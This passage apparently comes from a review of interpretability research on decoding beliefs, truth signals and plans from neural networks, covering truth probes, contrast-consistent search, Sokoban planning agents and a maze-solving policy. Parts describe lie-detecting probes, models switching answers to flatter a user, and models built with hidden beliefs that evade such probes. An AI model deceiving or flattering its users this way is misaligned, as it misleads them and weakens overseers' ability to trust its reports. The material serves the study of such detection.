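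Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted that a transformer with one attention head would have trouble when the process tends to switch states at each step, because the corrections then have to alternate between positive and negative, and attention weights can't be negative. A one-head transformer did learn an incomplete version of the belief states and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem.

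Another departure from Bayes's rule occurs when the world has several parts. Suppose an agent looks after two machines that share a power supply. It has credence 0.2 that the first is faulty, 0.2 that the second is faulty, and 0.15 that both are. An agent that stored only the two separate credences would lose the joint credence of 0.15, and if it treated the faults as independent, it would calculate 0.04 instead.

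Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on symbols that combined the outputs of five hidden processes, as reported in *Transformers learn factored representations*. A joint belief state for all five processes would need 242 dimensions, while a separate belief state for each would need 10 in total. When the processes were independent, so that separate belief states were sufficient, most of the variation in the activations fell within about 11 dimensions. The researchers then added noise by replacing some symbols with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still began by learning separate beliefs. They kept these throughout training when there was little noise, and added dimensions only later when there was more. An observer could therefore decode an accurate credence about each part of the world from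 a network whose credences about combinations of those parts were wrong.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Nobody can calculate the exact belief states for ordinary English, because nobody knows the process that generates it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden process to the text. A language model wrote ordinary passages while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of one), the steering had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring direction, so Jerpelea could calculate the exact probability of each direction given the text so far. Jerpelea then trained a new model, with 110 million parameters, on the passages alone.

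A linear probe on this model explained 49% of the variance in the correct belief states. Its top guess was the true direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact calculation. A control model learned from text that had the same eight directions but could jump to any of them. A probe on that model explained 41% of the variance. The two models did equally well on text before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring does not help. The eight-point difference is therefore evidence that the main model had learned how the hidden state moves, but most of the score did not depend on this.

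Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Llama-3.2-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the curve, and its activations varied smoothly with the curve's mean and spread. The researchers then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. A Bayesian who assumed a single fixed curve would average all the numbers, and would still expect a mean of only about 392 after 300 numbers from the new curve. Llama's predictions moved to 700 much faster. A Bayesian who thought the curve might change could also adapt quickly, so Llama's behavior departs from Bayes's rule only if we assume the curve never changes.

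The researchers also edited the activations to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 made the predictions far too spread out. Moving them along the curved path on which the natural activations lie kept the spread about right. But the researchers edited the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so the experiment doesn't show that any earlier computation uses the mean as a belief.

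Belief states are even harder to find when the hidden process is unknown. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. The main test was whether a position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed near the corners, in the interior, or both, while none of three random groups passed. Only one of the five also had a positive result in a steering test. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but it had passed the main test only near the corners. A belief state should also be informative in the interior, where the credences are intermediate. *Stories in Space* (2026) treats a language model's beliefs about the emotions in a story as a probability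 distribution that shifts as the story unfolds. The process behind the text is unknown there too, so the correct distribution can't be calculated for comparison.

### A summary or a probability

An agent can carry a perfect summary of its evidence without using it as a probability. Suppose a machine's condition never changes, and the inspection agent starts with credence 0.1 in a fault. After *r* rattles and *s* silences, the log-odds of a fault are

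$$-2.20 + 0.81\,r - 1.79\,s$$

A linear probe could recover the correct credence after every history from a network that only counted rattles and silences. With the usual payoffs, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the credence is above 0.1, which happens when there have been more than about 2.2 rattles for each silence. The network could make every choice correctly by applying this ratio rule, without representing a probability.

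The difference would show if the payoffs changed. If an inspection cost 5 instead of 1, the agent should inspect only at a credence above 0.5. A network with a fixed rule about rattles would keep inspecting too often, whereas one that correctly combined its counts with the new cost would be using them as a credence, whatever form they took. Both Lambrechts et al. and Hennig et al. trained each agent with a fixed reward scheme, so its hidden states may summarise only what that scheme made relevant. Hennig et al. point out that a full belief state would serve for any goal in the same environment, and they leave testing networks with several goals to future work.

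An intervention could test whether a network also uses its belief state to form the next one. Suppose a recurrent network is trained on the repeating pattern of 0, 1 and a random digit. After it reads "0, 1", the observer replaces its hidden state with the one that follows "1, 0". The network's prediction for the next digit should stay at one half, but if that digit is 0, the network should then predict a 1 instead of another 0. The same edit to the final activations of a one-layer transformer would not change this later prediction, because the next position is computed from the original symbols. None of the three earlier experiments, on recurrent agents, value-estimating networks and small transformers, included such an edit.

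An imperfect score, such as a probe explaining 49% of the variance in the correct belief states, could mean that the network's credences are inaccurate or that the probe recovers them poorly. The network's predictions can help distinguish these cases, because a network that predicts almost as well as the exact calculation must have most of the relevant information somewhere.

Even a perfect score does not show what the credences are about. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same stream of symbols, and they expect networks to learn belief states for the smallest one. A network trained only to predict rattles would not predict them any better by distinguishing a fault from anything else that would produce the same pattern. A researcher who calls its decoded state a credence in a fault is relying on knowledge of how the data arose, which no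 one has for most of the text a language model processes.

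## Truth and confidence signals in language models

Nobody can calculate the correct credences for ordinary text, but people know whether many sentences are true. Most searches for a language model's credences therefore start with sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and look for activations that separate the true sentences from the false.

The usual ways of measuring a person's credences work poorly on language models. For example, an experimenter can ask someone to announce a credence *x* in a claim, then pay them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose credence is 0.8 expects to earn the most by announcing 0.8. But as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

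Language models output probabilities of tokens, but credences are about propositions. An observer could ask a model whether a machine is faulty and treat the probability of the token "Yes" as the model's credence that it is faulty. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that this inference needs a principle connecting token probabilities to credences, and that it isn't obvious why we should accept one. A model that imitates people might favour "Yes" only because people usually give that answer.

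### What the probes predict

Researchers have mostly used three methods to look for credences in the activations instead.

| Method | What the probe learns from | What its output estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised truth probe | Sentences that people have labelled true or false | Whether the sentence the model is reading is true |
| Consistency method | Pairs of opposite answers, without labels | Which answer is true, if the method has found truth at all |
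| Correctness probe | The model's own answers, marked right or wrong | Whether the model's answer is right |

None of these probes is trained on the model's credences, because nobody knows what those credences are. If a probe outputs 0.8 for a sentence, that number is the probe's confidence in its own prediction.

A probe trained to predict whether sentences are true can easily give outputs that differ from the model's credences. Suppose that a probe can't distinguish between 100 sentences, and that the model is correctly certain that 80 of them are true and the other 20 are false. The probe does best by outputting 0.8 for every sentence, although the model doesn't have credence 0.8 in any of them. A probe's outputs can also be more extreme than the model's credences. If a model has credence 0.6 in every true sentence and 0.4 in every false one, a probe that detects the difference will learn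 to output almost 1 for the true sentences and almost 0 for the false ones, because it is trained to predict the truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that an output of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't classify the sentence.

### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of training. When they tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy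 fell to 37–41%.

Since about half the negated statements were true, these probes did worse than guessing. They apparently responded to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" much as they did to "The earth orbits the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in general.

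Other early results were more encouraging. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark probed activations they had first identified as influencing the model's output. They found truth directions that carried over between topics and between sentence structures. They could also use these directions to change a model's true-or-false answers, which is evidence that the model used them. But a state that recorded only "true" or "false", without any degree of confidence, could pass the same test.

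### The consistency loss

People can only label sentences they know to be true or false, and their labels may reflect common mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1. If *p*<sup>+</sup> is the number for "Yes" and *p*<sup>−</sup> the number for "No", training minimises the average over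 all questions of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller number towards zero. Some examples show how they combine:

| *p*<sup>+</sup> | *p*<sup>−</sup> | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
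|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the method favors outputs near 0 and 1 even when the model is unsure, which is a problem for anyone looking for credences. If the inspection agent were a language model with credence 0.2 in a fault, a probe that correctly output 0.2 and 0.8 would have a higher loss than one that output 0 and 1.

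The method was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (The section "When a language model's internals and its behaviour disagree" covers the comparison between probes and answers.) The method's loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

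Burns and colleagues (2022) hoped that few features other than truth would be consistent between the "Yes" and "No" answers to a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also meet this condition. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs *h* for "Yes" and 1 − *h* for "No" has a consistency loss of zero, because its outputs add up to 1, and a confidence loss of zero, because one of them is always 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such feature, or that training would find such a probe.

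Farquhar and colleagues tested what the trained probes detect. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than chance. Many of them instead detected with perfect accuracy which word the prompt contained. In another experiment, the prompt described someone called Alice as an expert and gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The model might have believed Alice, since the prompt recommended her judgement, but this can't explain the result with the random words.

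The consistency loss may not contribute much. A simpler method works without the loss, taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and is about 97–98% as effective. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the normalisation step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the method relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

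A natural remedy is to demand more consistency. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests training a probe on every layer, using several rewordings of each claim and its negation, and measuring how far the probes' outputs are from a single probability distribution over many claims. If they are close, it suggests, we might say that the model has beliefs about those claims. This test would probably rule out features like "Banana", which have no stable relation to what the claims mean. But a probe that tracked Alice's opinions would still pass if those opinions were coherent.

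### Layers, instructions and difficulty

More recent experiments have looked at when a truth direction works. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false sentence above every true one.

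In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 on. On negated sentences, the same kind of probe scored about 0 at layers 4 to 10, but did well from the middle layers on. In the early layers, the activations mostly encode a mixture of truth and whether the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses in negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and a direction with the same meaning in both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the second direction explained more than the first.

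This may help explain some failures on negated sentences, but probably not the original failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. They probed the last of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers and two other layers near the end, where the two directions should have separated if this model works the same way. Their model was older, and their probes were nonlinear and trained on different sentences.

The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. The question also improved transfer between subjects. A probe trained on one-operation sums scored 0.96 on facts about cities without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without the question and scored 0.96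 with it. One explanation is that the question prompts the model to judge a sentence that it would otherwise only process. If so, the probe may be detecting an active judgement, in Chalmers's terms, that the question produced rather than one that already existed.

Truth directions work less well on sentences that take several steps to check. In one task, the model read sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. The first probe's score shows that the information was present in the activations, so the second probe failed because its direction didn't carry over. The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. With one of the instructions, a probe trained on sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13",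 scored only 0.59 on other sums of the same kind. If the model can't do such sums without writing anything down, it should be unsure of the answer, and no probe for its credences could separate the true sums from the false ones. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they couldn't tell whether the model didn't know the answers or the probe failed to detect what it knew.

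### Different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definition, observation, logic, fiction and ethics. For example, "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four.

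Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the five kinds of truth did not transfer to flattery. They asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer, and the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies. But deferring to an expert can be reasonable. If the model changed its mind in some of these cases, a probe that detected its credence should not have flagged them as lies.

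A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies together did well on every one of them, so there is a direction that works across the whole set. Ying and colleagues argue that a model can contain both general truth directions and narrower ones, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture. They could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights, *w*<sub>*A*</sub>, with the weights of a probe trained on the new subject, *w*<sub>*B*</sub>:

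$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where Σ records how the activations for the new subject vary together. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98), much better than the ordinary angle between the two directions did (0.56). The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on the new sentences. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still agree, if they differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. A small angle between truth directions is good evidence that they are related, but a large one is weak evidence that they aren't.

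The best direction for reading truth may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of a correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. On average, steering along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5%, and steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and steering rarely changed which answer was more probable. The general direction also mixed factual truth with flattery, which was irrelevant to the questions. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that the general direction is a credence that guides the model's answers.

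Two further studies suggest that lie-detecting probes may be less reliable in new situations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning, and found that the probes did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report that many probes also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, a problem relevant to the section "Which reading counts as the agent's own attitude".

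### Stable readings and stable beliefs

A person who knows that Surat is in India shouldn't change their mind after hearing about an imaginary city. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this kind of stability. The tests used true and false sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings, plus sentences about things from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

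One version of the test retrained the probe with the fictional or invented sentences relabelled as true. Of the true sentences that the original probe had classified as true, the new probe reclassified fewer than 2% of those about cities, 4% of those about medicines and 8% of those about word meanings. The other version put 100 fictional or invented sentences into the prompt and asked the model whether a true sentence was true, false or neither. After reading invented sentences, the typical model changed about half of its earlier "true" answers about cities, and between half and two thirds of those about word meanings. After reading fictional sentences, it changed between 17% and 34% of its earlier "true" answers.

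The first version retrains the probe on different labels, which doesn't change the model or its activations. It shows that true sentences stay easy to separate from the others when the labels change. The second version changes what the model has read. These figures therefore don't establish that a model's beliefs are stable inside and that only its answers change. To compare the two versions, an observer would have to apply the original probe to activations recorded after the model had read the invented sentences.

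### Whether the model's own answer is right

A correctness probe predicts whether a model's answer is right, rather than whether a given sentence is true. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, a correctness probe should give that answer a low value, just as a truth probe should give a low value to the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia". But a correctness probe can also do well by detecting hard questions or long answers, without detecting anything about the model's confidence.

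Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They collected answers to trivia questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate:

| Model's answer | Added word | Correct prediction |
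|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Accurate |
| Right | False | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | Accurate |

The four cases appear in equal numbers, so neither the answer alone nor the added word alone reveals the correct prediction. Nonlinear probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on a second set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on a third. They beat ordinary correctness probes in five of the six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens.

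The improvement is real but modest, and the design doesn't exclude shortcuts as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. Suppose 60% of short answers are right and 60% of long answers are wrong. A probe could be right 60% of the time by predicting "accurate" whenever a short answer came with "True" or a long one with "False", and "inaccurate" otherwise. A nonlinear probe can learn to combine these two features by itself, so the linear probes are better evidence that the model had combined them. The best linear probes scored lower on the original set of questions, between 0.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for the nonlinear probes.

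### Whether the values behave like credences

AUROC and accuracy can't show that a probe has found degrees of belief. AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, so rescaling them all into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 would leave it unchanged. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each output falls. Credences have to meet stricter conditions, the simplest being that the values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

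The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but Levinstein and Herrmann's early probes clearly violated this rule. At the last layer, they classified 82.6% of the factual statements correctly but only 40.8% of the negated ones. If the statements chosen for negation were typical, the probe was right about the original and wrong about the negation in at least 41.8% of pairs. Both values in those pairs were on the same side of 0.5, so they couldn't add up to 1. Newer probes classify more sentences correctly, but apparently nobody has tested directly whether their values for opposite sentences add up to 1. The consistency method gets sums close to 1, but only because it trains the probe to produce them.

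Conjunctions provide another test, because a coherent agent's credence in "*A* and *B*" can't be higher than its credence in *A* or in *B*. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts also worked on conjunctions of two facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on both "and" and "or" sentences, but did better on "and". Neither result shows that the probes give a conjunction a value no higher than either part's. A probe that gave 0.9 to *A*, 0.7 to *B* and 0.95 to "*A* and *B*" would classify all three correctly if they were true, but no coherent agent could have those credences. The comparison between a conjunction and its parts also seems to be untested.

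Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed study of coherence. They trained probes on 12 models to classify sentences as true, false or neither, using invented sentences as the examples of "neither". They trained further probes on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", then checked whether the values for *x*, *P* and the conditional could all come from one probability distribution. At most 0.21% of the combinations were exactly coherent. But making them coherent typically required changing each value by only 1.5 percentage points for sentences about cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

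This approximate coherence is weaker evidence for credences than it seems, because the probes were trained on labels that were already coherent. Dies and colleagues labelled each conditional by applying a fixed rule to the truth values of its two parts. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would be exactly coherent, whatever the model's degrees of belief were. Dies and colleagues describe the values as estimates of how much the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of its credences.

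Their main measure also differs from an ordinary conditional credence. The inspection agent's credence in a fault given a rattle was 0.2, its credence in a fault and a rattle together (0.09) divided by its credence in a rattle (0.45). Under the rule, "Given a rattle, the machine is faulty" counts as true if there is a rattle and a fault, false if there is a rattle but no fault, and neither if there is no rattle. The value for "true" would therefore be 0.09. Dies and colleagues also tried a second method, which leaves out the "neither" cases and so would give 0.2. It starts from sentences of the form "*x* and *P*", and they found that reversing the order of the two parts changed the estimates, although a credence in a conjunction shouldn't depend on that order.

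The decoded values have some connection to behaviour. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if its value stays high given most of the other statements that the probe does not classify as false. They paired beliefs with similar values but different stability, then repeatedly challenged the model's answers in conversation. On average, the less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of them. Relations between the decoded values therefore seem to carry some information about the model that a single value lacks.

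The remaining test is calibration: about 80% of the sentences to which a probe assigns 0.8 should be true. Many probes output a distance from a boundary, which isn't a probability. Dies and colleagues converted such scores into probabilities using a separate set of labelled sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann plotted how well calibrated their probes were on scientific facts. But calibration compares a probe's outputs with the facts rather than with the model's credences. If the designer of an inspection agent had misjudged its sensor, the agent's credences would be miscalibrated, and a perfectly calibrated probe would fail to match them.

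### Decoding whole propositions

All these probes assign a value to a sentence the observer has chosen. They can't reveal what else the model represents, and the value may depend on the sentence's wording. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, try to read propositions directly from the model's internal states. For example, after a model reads that Ana is a nurse and Ben is a cook, their method should produce the propositions that Ana works as a nurse and that Ben works as a cook.

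The same four concepts would be active if Ana were the cook, so detecting them isn't enough to tell who has which property. To pair each name with its property, the method also looks for a part of the activation space in which the two are similar. Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple templates with a limited set of properties, but the probes still worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They also stayed accurate in some tests where the model's own answers misreported the text.

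This method addresses the first of Chalmers's two steps, finding which proposition the active concepts form. It doesn't complete the second step, because the model may represent what a text says without believing it. The method also lists propositions without a degree of confidence for each. From a report that a machine is "probably faulty", it might recover the proposition that the machine is faulty, but the observer would need another way to find out how likely the model considers that to be.

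## Goals and plans in agents trained to act

Utilities are harder to locate than credences because an observer can check a decoded utility only against other facts about the same agent, mainly its choices, and not against calculated probabilities or a list of true sentences.

The training reward gives only a hypothesis about what the agent values, so it cannot serve as an outside standard. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. If every faulty machine in training was old, an agent that wanted to inspect old machines would have earned as much reward as one that wanted to catch faults.

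An agent may also pursue a goal without ranking outcomes. Suppose that training leaves the inspection agent with the rule "inspect after a rattle". Following the rule catches faults, but the agent stores nothing about how good it is to catch one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists distinguish goals from habits of this kind. An experimenter lets a rat learn where to find water in a maze, then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence that a goal was guiding it. An inspection agent that only followed its rule would keep inspecting after rattles even if catching faults became worthless.

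Even a genuine goal may not take the form of a number for each outcome. Abel and Ho discuss a proof that for some goals, no reward function that looks only at the current situation can rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Suppose an agent looks after two machines and its goal is to treat them alike, either inspecting both or skipping both. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for inspecting and skipping the first machine, and *c* and *d* the rewards for the second. The acceptable policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable totals, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. An observer who searched only for a value for each inspection would miss this goal.

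### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Plans have proved easier to find than utilities. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a DRC agent that plays this game. The agent is model-free, which means that its designers gave it no model of the game to search through, such as the one MuZero has. It is a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move. DRC agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time before they start, which suggests but doesn't prove that they plan.

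Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict what would happen at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 activations that a layer keeps for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that was given the square's contents instead. The network must therefore have brought information to that square from elsewhere on the board.

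Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

They then tried to change the plans, using puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. Edits to the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In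 the first layer, edits to a box's route succeeded only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on standard puzzles that need long plans, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They measured how well each probe predicted the future, and how often the agent's action changed to match when they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction. The predictive score in this table, F1, penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 100.

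| What the probe predicts | Predictive score | Successful edits, average (%) | Successful edits, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing along either rarely changed what the agent did. Only editing along the probe for box directions had a strong effect. Its average success rate was only 49.3%, partly because the agent resisted edits that would have pushed a box into a position from which the agent could not retrieve it. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

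Edits to the agent's own route nearly always worked for Bush and colleagues but rarely did here. Differences between the puzzles probably explain much of this. In Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the agent had to walk some way before it reached any boxes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the agent's planned direction controls its moves only when it isn't pushing a box.

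This later study also identified plans without using probes. Each layer of the network has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In some channels, a high number at a square means that the agent plans to push a box right from there, and other channels represent pushes in other directions. Directly editing these channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the agent's own moves, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits made using the probes. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Erasing the memory in all 59 channels that held paths cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, and erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

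### Why a plan is not a utility

The outcomes an agent plans for are evidence about its goals. If its plans end with boxes on targets in thousands of different puzzles, it very probably has some tendency to put them there. But because a plan contains only the chosen course of action, it doesn't show how much the agent preferred that course to the alternatives, or how the agent would rank outcomes it never had to choose between. An agent that valued a box on a target at 1 and an agent that valued it at 10 could form identical plans.

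When Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan, it took a longer route but still solved the puzzle, so the edit had left its goal unchanged. In the study on standard puzzles, the agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. It also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these circles, which suggests that it was circling to get more time to plan. None of these observations reveals a stored number for how good it is to finish the puzzle.

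Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for such numbers. Besides choosing moves, the network outputs an estimate of its future reward, which was used to train it. A probe on the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variance in this estimate. But the researchers suspect that the probe was indirectly counting the steps the agent was going to take, since the number of steps almost completely determines the estimate. When they probed individual squares, they found no separate values for competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

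### A mouse and its cheese

An older experiment shows how easily an observer can mistake a belief for a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the mouse earned a reward only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top right, and in some mazes did neither. An observer who assumed that the mouse valued what it had been rewarded for would often have predicted the wrong destination.

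The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, with 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. Setting a single activation in one of them to a large positive number often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. They also replaced all 11 channels with their values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing the channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

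Mini and colleagues called these channels goal representations. But the cheese's location is a fact about the maze, and a mouse that wants cheese will go wherever it believes the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the mouse even if its desire stayed the same.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. The researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" during a run made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in an earlier blog post with the same title, suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the mouse, while adding it gives the mouse no new information. If the vector had encoded a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more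 often. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was in the same place or nearby, as expected if it records the cheese's location. Subtracting the vector wasn't always equivalent to removing the cheese, since the mouse behaved differently in the two cases in some mazes.

A reader of the post made the same objection, that the channels might only encode where the cheese is. One reply was that any motivation must be built from simpler steps that aren't themselves motivations, and that the channels belong to a circuit that attracts the mouse to cheese. The whole circuit may do this, but the experiments identified an input to it, and a utility would have to be in the part that turns that input into a choice.

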